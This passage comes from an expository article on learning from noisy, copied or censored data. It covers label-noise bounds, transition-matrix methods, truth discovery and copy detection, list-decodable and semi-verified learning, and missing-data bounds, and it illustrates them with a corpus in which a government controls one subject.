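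A second theorem concerns a learner that ignores the errors altogether. It treats every stated answer as true and picks the rule that conflicts with the fewest documents, as Angluin and Laird's customs official did. Its extra error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\hat f) - R(f^*)\right] \;\leq\; \varepsilon + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right),$$

where $V$ measures how varied the candidate rules are and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes that the rule that best predicts the stated answers is among the candidates. With unlimited data, the gap between the two bounds is only $\varepsilon/K$. It arises because the learner in the lower bound may know which questions have a weak signal and guess at random on those, while the learner that ignores errors believes the documents there too.

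The lower bound also applies to cleaning a corpus by analysing the corpus itself, because a program that filters documents, reweights them or estimates error rates still takes the noisy data and returns a rule. In the worst case, such a program can improve only slightly on doing nothing. It can do much better on some corpora, but only if its assumptions about the errors are right, and no one can confirm those assumptions from the corpus alone. Im and Grigas also conclude that, without further assumptions or clean samples, correction methods have no advantage in the worst case.

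Some questions with zero signal are still answerable despite the lower bound. In the previous section, the signal strength was zero at every real factory accident, yet a reader could identify them all because the same two error rates applied everywhere. The theorem is about a learner that cannot rely on such a restriction.

It also allows cleaning methods to help in practice. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a large neural network trained directly on noisy labels often memorises the errors, and that more elaborate methods then beat it by a wide margin. They avoided this by taking features from a network trained without the noisy labels and fitting a simple linear classifier to them. They tested it on CIFAR-10N, a set of small pictures in ten classes labelled by human annotators. When trained on the worst version, in which 40% of the labels are wrong, the classifier still classified 95.7%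 of test pictures correctly, compared with 96.3% for the best specialised method. Zhu and colleagues estimated that no more than about 4% of the pictures had zero signal, which explains how so many errors could do so little damage. The annotators often made mistakes, but they rarely agreed on the same wrong answer for the same kind of picture.

### A corpus with one controlled subject

A corpus might cover 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with 100 documents on each. A government controls 200 of the questions, or 2%, and 90% of the documents on each of these state a falsehood. On the other 9,800 questions, 20% of the documents are wrong at random.

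The signal strength on an ordinary question is $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.6$. On a controlled question the same calculation gives $(0.1-0.5)/(1-0.5) = -0.8$, which the definition replaces with 0. A learner that follows the majority will get almost all ordinary questions right and almost all controlled ones wrong. It scores 98% overall, and its errors are the falsehoods that the government wanted people to believe.

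About 214,000 of the million documents are false, and only 18,000 of those concern the controlled subject. Removing the other 196,000 would leave the score at 98%. A corpus with no controlled subject and random errors in 45% of its documents would contain more than twice as many falsehoods. Its signal strength would be 0.1 everywhere, so a learner would need about 36 times as many documents per question for the same reliability. With enough documents, though, it could get every question right.

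For this corpus $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $K$ is 2, so the unavoidable loss in the worst case is 1%. A reader who knew which 200 questions the government controlled could reach that figure by tossing a coin for each one. If she also knew that most documents on those questions were false, she could get all 200 right by choosing the minority answer. She could not learn either fact from the corpus.

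Testing the learner on unseen documents would make the problem worse. Researchers often set aside part of the noisy data to choose between models, as Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020) did with 10% of their training examples in *Part-dependent Label Noise*. In this corpus, that test would select the wrong model, because one that repeated the government's claims would agree with 80.2% of the held-out documents, while one that was always correct would agree with 78.6%.

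The controlled questions also look like the most reliable part of the corpus. Documents agree with one another 90% of the time on these questions and 80% on the others. With enough documents per question, the 200 questions with the strongest agreement would be the 200 controlled ones. This matters because many methods for instance-dependent error begin by collecting examples that look trustworthy.

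### Similar questions with similar error rates

Researchers have proposed several restrictions on how errors vary, to try to make the transition matrix identifiable again. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that the more alike two instances are, the more similar their matrices should be. The idea comes from picture labelling, where people tend to mistake similar blurry pictures for the same wrong thing. Their method first extracts a set of examples whose labels it can treat as correct. It also finds each picture's seven nearest neighbours and adds a penalty when neighbours with the same stated label have different estimated matrices.

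Liu and colleagues explain that if a picture and its two nearest neighbours share the same true answer and the same error rates, their three stated answers work like three independent labels for one picture, which is enough to identify the matrix. They cite an earlier experiment in which more than 99% of pictures had the same true answer as their two nearest neighbours when a network trained on clean labels measured the similarity. When the network had learned from noisy labels, the figure was mostly around 80% or higher.

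Falsehoods that cover a whole subject can completely satisfy the smoothness assumption. If newspapers lie about every strike at the same rate, each question about a strike has the same error rates as its neighbours. A reader could treat strikes as a separate subject with class-dependent errors and try to recover the truth with the methods of the previous section. Whether the reports contain enough information to do so depends on how the newspapers lie.

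If newspapers reverse the truth about strikes 90% of the time, the reader faces only the mirror-image problem described in the previous section, and one independently checked strike would solve it.

A government is more likely to have newspapers deny strikes whether or not they happened. Suppose they deny 90% of real strikes and 90% of invented ones. The error rates are then $\rho_1 = 0.9$ and $\rho_0 = 0.1$, and the denominator in the recovery formula, $1-\rho_1-\rho_0$, is zero. Reports confirm 10% of the rumours in both groups, so a reader cannot use the counts to tell real strikes from invented ones, and checking one rumour would not help the reader judge the next.

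Assuming that similar questions have similar error rates can also mislead at the edge of a controlled subject. A censor's list may include a strike at a state-owned mine but not a strike at a mine abroad, although questions about the two look almost alike. A method that makes this assumption would lower its estimated error rate for the state-owned mine towards the rate for the foreign one, and so treat the false reports as more reliable. Using a single estimate for both subjects has the same fault. In the corpus above, pooling all the questions would give an error rate of 21.4%, close to the true rate for ordinary questions and far below the 90% for controlled ones. Liu and colleagues prove that fitting one matrix to two groups produces a total error proportional to the difference between the groups' matrices.

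### Errors that attach to parts

Xia and colleagues assume instead that errors attach to parts of an item. A picture of a dog might contain ears, fur and a tail, and people might misread each part in a characteristic way. The method describes each picture as a weighted mixture of $r$ parts and uses the same weights to mix $r$ transition matrices:

$$T(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} h_j(x)\,P^j,$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the weight of part $j$ in the picture and $P^j$ is the matrix for that part. The weights add up to 1. Learning the matrices takes at least $r$ anchor points for each possible answer, which the method picks from the noisy data if nobody supplies them.

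For text, the parts might be a place, a kind of event and a date. This could make a censor's habits easier to learn, because a matrix for "strike" would apply to strikes the learner had never seen. But the learner needs anchor points about strikes to estimate that matrix. If it picks the points where documents agree most, it will pick false answers in a subject the censor controls and estimate that reports about strikes are unusually accurate.

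Mixing can also fail when control depends on a combination of parts. Suppose documents are wrong 90% of the time about strikes in the capital, but only 20% of the time about strikes elsewhere or football in the capital. If "strike" and "capital" each have a weight of one half, their error rates must average 90%, so neither can be below 80%. The error rate for football in the capital would then be at least 40%, double the true figure. The model would need a separate part for "strike in the capital", and someone would have to know to look for it.

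*MIND* (Ren, 2026) combines ideas about similarity and parts to handle the often systematic mistakes of automatic labelling systems. For example, a system that labels three-dimensional scans of rooms may repeatedly mislabel thin objects. The method sorts items into a limited number of error modes, each with its own matrix. Ren proves that these matrices are identifiable if each mode has some items that belong to it alone and the truth is the most common stated answer within every mode. A controlled subject breaks the second condition, because the truth is in the minority there.

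Ren's method estimates each matrix by comparing the stated answers with the model's predictions. If the model has learned the official answer about strikes, its predictions will match 90% of the documents, and the method will estimate a 10% error rate. It would estimate 20% for honest subjects, so it would rank the government's reports as more accurate.

### Causal structure

*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-Dependent Label Noise* divides each item into two components. The noise-resistant component determines the true answer and is not affected by the hidden causes of error. The noise-sensitive component is affected by those causes and helps produce the wrong label. In a photograph of a handwritten 5, the shape of the strokes might belong to the resistant component, and a shadow that makes the 5 look like a 6 might belong to the sensitive one.

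The paper proves that a form of the transition matrix is identifiable if the learner can recover the noise-sensitive component, and that the resistant component's effect on the true answer is identifiable if the learner can recover the resistant component. Both conditions are strong, and the method also needs to observe some of the true answers, so it uses co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and treat the examples they fit most easily as correct.

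On a controlled question, the examples that repeat the official answer are the easiest to fit. Co-teaching would tend to keep the 90 false documents and discard the 10 true ones as errors, so the cleaned corpus would contain a larger share of false documents than the original.

The division into components may fail as well. A photograph still shows the strokes of the 5 after someone labels it a 6. A newspaper article about a strike has no such independent record of the event, because the person who falsified the conclusion could also have invented the details. If the censor missed something, such as a notice that the mine had closed for a week, a learner might be able to use it. Liu and colleagues give a version of this idea that uses features of an item as additional labels. Each feature must carry information about the true answer, and the features must be independent of one another given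 that answer. When nobody has identified the groups with different error rates, their theorem requires $2GK-1$ features, where $G$ is the number of groups and $K$ is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, two groups require 7 features and ten groups require 39.

### Where these methods succeed

The methods do improve accuracy when training pictures are mislabelled. The table shows the percentage of clean test pictures that each method classified correctly, next to the result of ordinary training from the same paper. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, and the researchers gave half of the training pictures wrong labels. The labelling errors in Clothing1M, a set of clothing pictures, arose in real use. The papers used different training set-ups, so their results on CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable.

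| Assumption | Paper | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, method | Clothing1M, ordinary training | Clothing1M, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar items have similar error rates | Cheng and colleagues | 58.9 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| Errors attach to parts | Xia and colleagues | 38.9 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| Causal structure | *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-Dependent Label Noise* | 39.4 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 72.3 |

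The gains were smaller on real errors than on artificial ones. Xia and colleagues also tested their method on text, using about 14,000 training documents in 20 classes. With half the labels wrong, it raised accuracy from 54.8% to 62.8%. However, the task was to sort documents by class, and the text was intact, so the learner did not have to judge whether a document was true.

The artificial errors were also unlike censorship. Xia and colleagues drew each item's error rate at random from a bell curve around the chosen average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An item's content affected which wrong label it received, but not how likely it was to receive one. Cheng and colleagues used the same procedure. At an average error rate of 20%, almost no item would have an error rate above 50%, and no subject would have a systematically higher error rate than another. This kind of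 test cannot show how well the methods would work on a subject whose data is 90% false in an otherwise mostly accurate corpus.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods based on transition matrices did much worse with instance-dependent errors than with evenly scattered ones. On images of blood cells, ordinary training was about 95% accurate when 20% of the labels had instance-dependent errors, 75% accurate when half did, and no more than 17% accurate when 90% did.

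The assumptions are reasonable within their limits. Pictures that look alike probably attract similar mistakes, and de Juan and colleagues note that even class-dependent methods have worked in practice when error rates varied between items. The assumptions let a learner apply what it knows about some items to similar ones. In a controlled subject, the learner has no correct answers to start from, so it spreads the false ones. It could spread a few answers checked outside the corpus in the same way, provided that the stated answers still vary with the truth.

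## Independent sources, copied sources and small trusted sets

A reader who has no checked answers can still learn about her sources by comparing them with one another. The methods so far mostly count how many documents give each answer. If the reader also knows which newspaper printed each report, she can see how often any two newspapers agree. Accurate newspapers agree often, because there is only one truth to report, while newspapers that make unrelated mistakes agree less. With enough comparisons, she can work out how accurate each newspaper is. This method fails when newspapers copy their mistakes from the same source.

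### Why two reports are too few

Suppose that 70% of a large set of rumours are true, and that newspapers wrongly deny 20% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 20% of the false ones. A reader who collects two independent reports on each rumour finds that 62% of all reports confirm their rumour, and that both reports confirm it in 46% of cases. Liu and colleagues give a second explanation that produces the same figures, apart from rounding, in which 80% of the rumours are true, and newspapers deny 24.2% of the true ones and confirm 7% of the false ones.

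The reader must estimate the share of rumours that are true and the two error rates. Her pairs of reports give only two figures for these three unknowns, the share of reports that confirm and the share of pairs in which both confirm. The share in which both deny follows from these. A third report on each rumour gives the missing figure. All three reports confirm 36.1% of rumours under the first explanation and 34.8% under the second, so several thousand rumours would be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

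Liu and colleagues prove that three reports are in general necessary and sufficient, provided that the reports are informative, conditionally independent and have the same error rates. This result rests on a more general theorem that the mathematician J. Kruskal proved in the 1970s. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) sets out the theorem's consequences for statistics.

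Give each source its own transition matrix, with one row for each true answer. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. With $K$ possible answers and $p$ conditionally independent sources, the matrices and the share of questions with each true answer are identifiable, up to renaming the answers, if

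$$I_1 + I_2 + \dots + I_p \;\geq\; 2K + p - 1 .$$

For yes-or-no questions, a source has rank 2 if how often it says "yes" depends on the correct answer. Three such sources have a total rank of 6, which just meets the condition's minimum of $2 \times 2 + 3 - 1 = 6$. Two have a total of 4 and would need 5. Recovery is impossible with two sources, though missing the condition doesn't by itself prove this. Allman and colleagues note Kruskal's observation that data from two sources never have a unique solution.

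A newspaper that denies 90% of strikes whether or not they happened has two identical rows, so its rank is 1. Adding it to two informative newspapers gives a total of 5, but three sources require 6. Allman and colleagues point out that such exceptions are vanishingly rare among all possible error rates, so a statistician is unlikely to meet one. That is reassuring when error rates arise by accident, but a censor who orders a denial regardless of the facts creates the exception deliberately.

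The theorem also requires every possible answer to be true some of the time. It therefore doesn't apply to reports about the bridge alone, since the true year never varies. The reader has to learn how reliable the sources are from their answers to many questions, and then use that to date the bridge.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians estimated error rates this way long before machine learning researchers did. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often the people who compile patients' records make mistakes, without knowing the patients' true responses. The algorithm alternates between estimating each observer's error rates as if its current guesses about the true responses were right, and revising those guesses by giving more weight to the observers who now seem accurate. The paper calls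 the algorithm a "slow but sure way" of finding the error rates that best explain the records.

For yes-or-no questions there is a shortcut that needs only a pocket calculator. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, developed it for programmers who label training data with several rough rules instead of by hand. Rescale each source's accuracy by doubling it and subtracting one, so that $a = 1$ for a source that is always right, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a source that is always wrong. Rescale the agreement rate of each pair in the same way and call it $c$. If the sources err independently, and are equally accurate on true and false claims, then

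$$c_{12} = a_1 a_2, \qquad c_{13} = a_1 a_3, \qquad c_{23} = a_2 a_3 .$$

The reader can observe the three values of $c$ and wants to find the three values of $a$. Multiplying the first two equations together and dividing by the third gives $a_1^2$.

Take three sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The first two agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%, so the values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then

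$$a_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64,$$

which gives $a_1 = 0.8$ and an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation for the other two sources gives 0.8 and 0.6. All three answers are correct, and the reader has used nothing but agreement rates. The square root could also be −0.8, which is the mirror-image solution again. Fu and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the sources are better than chance on average.

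A reader who knows how accurate each source is can do better than a majority vote. If true and false claims are equally common, the majority of these three sources is right 87.6% of the time, less often than the first source alone. When the other two both contradict the first source, the first is right in 60% of cases, so the reader should believe it.

### Two copies of a script

Now replace the second and third sources with two newspapers that print the same script. The script is right 20% of the time, and the honest newspaper is still right 90% of the time. The honest newspaper agrees with each copy on 26% of claims, so $c$ is −0.48 for both of those pairs. The copies always agree with each other, so $c$ is 1 for that pair. The method then gives

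$$a_{\text{honest}}^2 = \frac{(-0.48)\times(-0.48)}{1} = 0.2304, \qquad a_{\text{copy}}^2 = \frac{(-0.48)\times 1}{-0.48} = 1 .$$

The honest newspaper has an $a$ of 0.48 or −0.48, and the copies have 1 or −1. Since the honest newspaper and the copies disagree more often than not, their signs must differ. Under the assumption that most sources beat chance, the two copies must have 1 and the honest newspaper −0.48. The method therefore rates both copies 100% accurate and the honest newspaper 26% accurate.

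Nothing in the reports contradicts this result. The method infers a hidden answer that would explain why the sources agree, and here the script explains it perfectly. The method's accuracy estimates therefore measure agreement with the script. Dawid and Skene's procedure would make the same mistake if it started from the majority answer. The script always has the majority, so the copies would be rated perfectly accurate after one round, and later rounds would change nothing.

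If the reader checked one disputed rumour, she would probably find that she had chosen the wrong signs. Switching them would give estimates of 0% for the copies and 74% for the honest newspaper, but the true figures are 20% and 90%. The estimates would still be wrong because she would still be falsely assuming that the copies are independent.

A fourth newspaper can show that something is wrong. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the same product structure for larger groups of sources. Four sources form six pairs but have only four accuracies, so the pairs can contradict one another. Suppose the fourth newspaper is honest and right 80% of the time. Comparing the first newspaper with the fourth and one copy gives the first an accuracy of 90%, while comparing it with both copies still gives 74%. Some of the newspapers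 must therefore share errors, but the reports don't show which ones:

| | Script is usually false | Script is always true |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first honest newspaper | 90% | 26% |
| Accuracy of the second honest newspaper | 80% | 32% |
| Accuracy of the two newspapers that print the script | 20% | 100% |
| Newspapers that share errors | The two that print the script | The two honest ones |

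Both columns fit the reports exactly. In the right-hand column, the honest newspapers agree with each other 74% of the time because they make the same mistakes. The reader needs to know who copies from whom to choose between the columns. Fu and colleagues generally assume that the user supplies this information, though they mention that it can be estimated from the sources' votes.

Automatic sources can share errors without copying one another. Liu and colleagues warn that labels from several trained models are likely to be dependent because the models were trained in similar ways. Three language models trained on much the same web text may therefore count as far fewer than three independent sources.

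### Detecting copies by their shared errors

Researchers in truth discovery, the study of how to find the right values when databases conflict, have developed ways to detect copying. The main idea is that two sources may give the same true answer because both looked it up, but they are unlikely to give the same false answer by chance when many false answers are possible.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Two others copied from a third that is mostly wrong, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. Discounting the copies corrects two of these errors. For the last researcher, the three remaining sources each list a different employer, and the method picks the right one by giving more weight to the source that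 was most accurate about the other researchers.

Their test compares the probability of the data if one source copied from the other with the probability if both worked independently. Let $\rho$ be the error rate, $s$ the share of answers that a copier copies and $F$ the number of possible false answers to each question. Each question that both sources answer multiplies the odds of copying by

$$\underbrace{1-s+\frac{s}{1-\rho}}_{\text{same true answer}}, \qquad \underbrace{1-s+\frac{sF}{\rho}}_{\text{same false answer}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{1-s}_{\text{different answers}} .$$

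If each source has an error rate of 20%, a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source, and each question has 20 possible false answers, then a shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, a shared false answer by 80.2, and differing answers by 0.2. If the reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that one source copied from the other, two shared false answers raise it above 99%. The evidence is much weaker when there are few possible false answers. With only two, a shared false answer multiplies the odds by 8.2.

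The reader needs to know which answers are false before she can use the test, but she wants to use it to find that out. The method therefore alternates between estimating which answers are false and checking for copying. It makes a first estimate as if nobody had copied, uses that estimate to look for copying, then discounts the suspected copies and estimates again.

*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the process with ten sources that list the capitals of five American states. Three sources say that the capital of New York is New York City, three say Albany and three say Buffalo. After one round, the method gives New York City a probability of 84% and Albany 7%. But two of the sources that say New York City also share false answers about New Jersey and Florida, and the method puts the chance that they are independent at 0.004%. Albany's probability rises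 to 77% by the second round and ends at 94%.

The method could correct the answer for New York because other sources exposed the copiers' errors on other states. For example, five of the nine sources that list a capital for New Jersey give Trenton. For Florida, no source lists the actual capital, Tallahassee, and the method ends up 92% confident in Orlando.

Copy detection also helps with real data. Li and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, it corrected half of the errors left by majority voting or by methods that considered only the accuracy of each source. But the user has to supply a starting probability of copying, the share of answers that copiers copy and the number of false answers, although the method can revise some of these as it runs. The method also assumes that the false answers are equally likely and that independent sources give the true answer more often than any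 particular false one. Dong and colleagues found that the results were not sensitive to their assumptions about how sources copy, but they did not test a subject on which copies of one falsehood are in the majority on every question.

Suppose that, after each of 50 mine accidents, seven newspapers print the government's false death toll and three others print the true toll, which they get from hospitals. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes how Dong and colleagues' basic method chooses each true value by majority voting, so it would start by accepting the government's figures. Whenever two of the accurate newspapers gave the same toll, the method would treat it as a shared false answer and multiply the odds that one had copied from the other by about 80. For two of the government newspapers, each shared answer would be classed as true and would multiply those odds by only 1.2. That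 factor would fall towards 1 as the method lowered its estimate of their error rate. The method would end up discounting the accurate newspapers as copies.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes is ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because there are few mistakes to find. If a news agency is reliable except about strikes, newspapers that copy it will look independent and accurate on every other subject. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests that a source is probably copying in part if its accuracy on the information it shares with another source differs greatly from its accuracy on the rest. But measuring accuracy again requires knowing which answers are true.

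Other signs of copying can be found without knowing which claims are true. Li and colleagues explain that programs for detecting copied documents search for long shared passages, which can reveal scripted news whether or not the script is accurate. The *Survey on Truth Discovery* describes researchers who looked for copying using Twitter's records of who follows and retweets whom. Developers who remove duplicates from a training corpus use a simple form of passage matching, but they could miss a script that each newspaper has rewritten in its own words.

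Once the reader knows which documents are copies, she can count each group of copies as one source. In the uniform bridge corpus, this could reverse the result. If the 70 documents that give 1934 all copied one guidebook, and the 30 that give 1931 are independent, then 1931 leads by 30 reports to one. If the 30 also copied a single source, the count is one to one, which leaves her with two candidates.

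### A short list of possible truths

When most of the data are untrustworthy, a learner may have to return a list of candidate answers instead of a single one. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study a dataset in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the points are real and the rest can be anything, including data chosen by an adversary. If $\alpha$ is one half, the false half could be a shifted copy of the real half. No method could tell which half was real, but a learner could report both possibilities.

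They call a problem $(m, \epsilon)$ list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most $m$ answers, at least one of which is within $\epsilon$ of the truth. In the bridge example, suppose the reader knows only that at least 30% of the documents are right. At most three years can each be given by at least 30% of the documents, so her list has at most three entries. The list contains 1931 and 1934 for the uniform corpus, and only 1931 for the scattered corpus. If she knew only that at least 3% were right, her list would include every year in the scattered corpus.

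The theorems concern harder problems, such as finding the average of points that each consist of many numbers. False points close to the real ones can shift the average only slightly, while those far away form a separate cluster, which the algorithm can list as another candidate. Charikar and colleagues prove that one candidate will be within about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the true average, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\sigma$ limits how widely the real points spread in any direction. If 4% of the points are real ($\alpha = 0.04$), this distance is about $5\sigma$, so even the closest candidate may not be very near the true average.

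In 2025, researchers showed that a longer list can be far more accurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, consider real points that follow a bell curve with a spread of 1 in every direction. Earlier algorithms had errors of at least the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$, and no algorithm can do better if the length of its list is limited to a polynomial in $1/\alpha$. Chen and colleagues prove that a list of length

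$$L = \exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

can contain a candidate within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the true average. They also prove that the list can't be substantially shorter, because the lower limit has the same form. The length does not depend on how many numbers make up each point, but it rises steeply with accuracy. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the exponent by four, so a list of 100 candidates would become one of 100 million. Their algorithm also needs an amount of data that includes a term of $\exp(L)$, which is about $10^{43}$ for a list of 100. The result shows what is possible in principle, and it is practical only for short lists.

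### Choosing from the list with verified data

Charikar and colleagues also introduced the semi-verified model, in which the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a small set of verified points. The learner uses the untrusted data to narrow the possibilities to a list of candidates, then uses the verified points to choose one. Choosing among $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified points, because each useful check can rule out a large share of the remaining candidates. For a thousand candidates, a few dozen checks might be enough.

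For the bell-curve problem, Chen and colleagues need on the order of $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ verified points. This total does not grow with the number of measurements in each point, so it can be far smaller than what a learner would need with verified points alone.

Unlike these points, each newspaper or document bears on many questions, so checking one question can show which sources to believe on others. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) analyse a similar case, in which a researcher hires workers to label data and most of the workers may be colluding. Suppose that 20% of the workers are honest and each has an error rate of at most 1% on any question, while the other 80% can answer however they like. A wrong answer can then get at most 80.2% of the votes, from all the colluders and 1% of the honest workers.

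The researcher can accept any answer with more support than that. If no answer does, she pays for a verified answer and drops every worker who got the question wrong. At least 19.8% of the workers are on each side, so the check always removes at least that share. Colluders risk removal unless they tell the truth, which does no harm. Zeng and Shen prove that the number of verified answers needed depends on the share of honest workers but not on the size of the learning problem.

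This is a strong result for a crowd that is 80% dishonest, but it requires the honest workers to be accurate on every question. If censorship silences the honest newspapers on one subject, a unanimous falsehood will pass the 80.2% test. The guarantee also applies to the error rate over all questions, so a learner can meet it and still be wrong about everything in a small controlled subject.

### What a verified set must cover

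A verified set can correct a controlled subject only if it includes questions from that subject. Charikar and colleagues require the verified points to come from the same distribution as the real data, and a set limited to harmless subjects would not meet that requirement. In the earlier corpus with 200 controlled questions, following the majority would give the right answer to every other question, so the reader could check any number of those others and find no reason to change her method.

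Random checks need many questions to find a small controlled subject. If 2% of questions are controlled, a random set of 50 has a 36% chance of missing them all, and the reader needs 149 questions for a 95% chance of including at least one. Someone who already suspects that the government controls news about strikes can check questions about strikes directly and avoid most of this work.

The most useful claims to check are those on which the sources disagree, because checking a claim on which they agree can't show which is better. The honest newspaper in the earlier example was right 90% of the time and the script 20%. They disagree on 74% of claims, and the honest newspaper is right in 97% of those cases, so checking one disputed claim will usually identify the better source.

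The set also needs both real and invented events. Suppose the reader checks 20 strikes that happened and finds that newspapers denied 18 of them. The newspapers might reverse the truth, which would make their denials good evidence that a strike took place. Or they might deny true and false strike rumours at the same rate, and then their reports contain no information about whether a strike took place. The reader can distinguish these cases only by also checking invented strikes, since newspapers that reverse the truth would confirm most of them.

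## Deletion of true statements

A reader can compare sources, or test them against a few checked facts, only if some accurate documents remain. A censor can make false documents the majority by deleting accurate ones, without writing any new ones.

Suppose a strike took place at a mine and people wrote 1,000 reports about it. Of these, 900 confirm the strike and 100 deny it. A censor deletes 882 of the confirmations (98%) and leaves all the denials. A reader then finds 18 confirmations and 100 denials, so only about 15% of the surviving reports are true.

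A forger could produce the same proportions by rewriting 747 of the confirmations as denials, which would leave 153 confirmations and 847 denials. A learner that relies only on proportions would treat the two corpora alike, and the relative signal strength is zero in both. The forged corpus is larger, but the difference in size helps only a reader who knows how many reports people originally wrote.

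Let $\pi$ be the share of the original reports that are true, $s_1$ the share of true reports that survive and $s_0$ the share of false reports that survive. Then

$$\frac{\text{surviving true reports}}{\text{surviving false reports}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

In the example this is $9 \times 0.02 = 0.18$, or 18 true reports to 100 false ones. The proportions depend on the ratio of the two survival rates, not on how much text disappears. If a server failure deleted 98% of all the reports at random, about 18 true ones and 2 false ones would remain, so 90% would still be true. The censor has to delete 89% of the true reports to make them equal in number to the false ones. If only 60% of the original reports had been true, deleting a third of the true ones would have been enough.

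### Data missing not at random

Data are missing at random when, among items with the same recorded characteristics, the missing ones have the same mix of values as the observed ones. An archive might lose more reports from one newspaper than from another, but if the losses within each newspaper did not depend on the reports' content, a reader could correct for them by weighting each newspaper by its original share of the archive. Data are missing not at random when the chance of losing an item depends on the missing value itself, as in censorship, which deliberately removes reports because of their content.

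The surviving reports cannot show which kind of loss occurred. All of these histories end with 18 confirmations and 100 denials:

| Original confirmations | Original denials | Confirmations deleted | Denials deleted | Original share confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 | None | None | 15% |
| 900 | 5,000 | 98% | 98% | 15% |
| 900 | 100 | 98% | None | 90% |
| 18 | 1,782 | None | 94% | 1% |

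Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the assumption that data are missing at random "non-refutable", because any observed data would be compatible with it. A reader who trusts the proportions among the surviving statements is making this assumption, perhaps without noticing.

### Worst-case bounds

It helps to know how many reports are missing, even if nobody knows what they said. Manski's approach is to work out what the data imply with no assumption about the missing part, and only then to add assumptions. The original share of confirmations is

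$$P(\text{confirm}) = P(\text{confirm}\mid\text{survives})\,P(\text{survives}) + P(\text{confirm}\mid\text{missing})\,P(\text{missing}).$$

The reader can observe the first product, which is 18 reports out of 1,000, or 0.018. She also knows that 88.2% of the reports are missing. The share of missing reports that confirmed the strike could be anything from 0 to 1, so

$$0.018 \;\leq\; P(\text{confirm}) \;\leq\; 0.018 + 0.882 = 0.90 .$$

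Every missing report here was a confirmation, so the upper limit is correct. The lower limit would be correct if they had all been denials.

The range of possible values for the original share of reports making a claim is as wide as the fraction of reports that are missing, however large the corpus is. Once half of the reports are missing, the remaining reports cannot establish what the majority originally said, even if they all agree.

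An assumption about the censor can narrow the interval. If the reader is sure that this government never deletes a denial, then all 882 missing reports were confirmations and the original share was exactly 90%. She may have good political reasons for believing this, but they come from outside the corpus. By Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger.

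Similar bounds exist for forgery. In the working paper *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), later published as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), Horowitz and Manski assume that the reader knows an upper limit $\lambda$ on the share of documents that are erroneous. If a share $q$ of the documents now confirm the strike, the original share lies between $q-\lambda$ and $q+\lambda$, cut off at 0 and 1. For the forged corpus, $q$ is 0.153 and $\lambda$ is 0.747, so the range is 0 to 90%, almost the same as for deletion.

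The range is narrower if errors occur independently of the documents' original content, which Horowitz and Manski call contaminated sampling. The limits are then $(q-\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ and $q/(1-\lambda)$, or 0 and 60% for the forged corpus. The true figure of 90% is outside this range because the forger rewrote only confirmations, which violates the assumption.

A reader who underestimates $\lambda$ will also draw wrong conclusions. Horowitz and Manski quote other statisticians as saying that gross errors commonly affect 1% to 10% of routine data. If the reader set $\lambda$ at 10%, the bounds on the forged corpus would be about 5% and 25%, and the reader would wrongly conclude that most of the original reports denied the strike.

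### Which documents disappear

What a learner can still recover depends on the censor's rule for choosing which documents to delete. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) studied this rule using posts collected from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. The researchers' software downloaded posts before censors had read them, then checked repeatedly whether they had been deleted. Censors removed about 13% of the posts.

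King and colleagues examined whether censors remove criticism of the state or posts about events that could bring people together outside the government's control, such as protests. They found that censors deleted about 80% of posts about three such events (the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou), whether the posts supported or criticised the state. Censors deleted about 10% of posts about the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices, again with little difference between supporters and critics.

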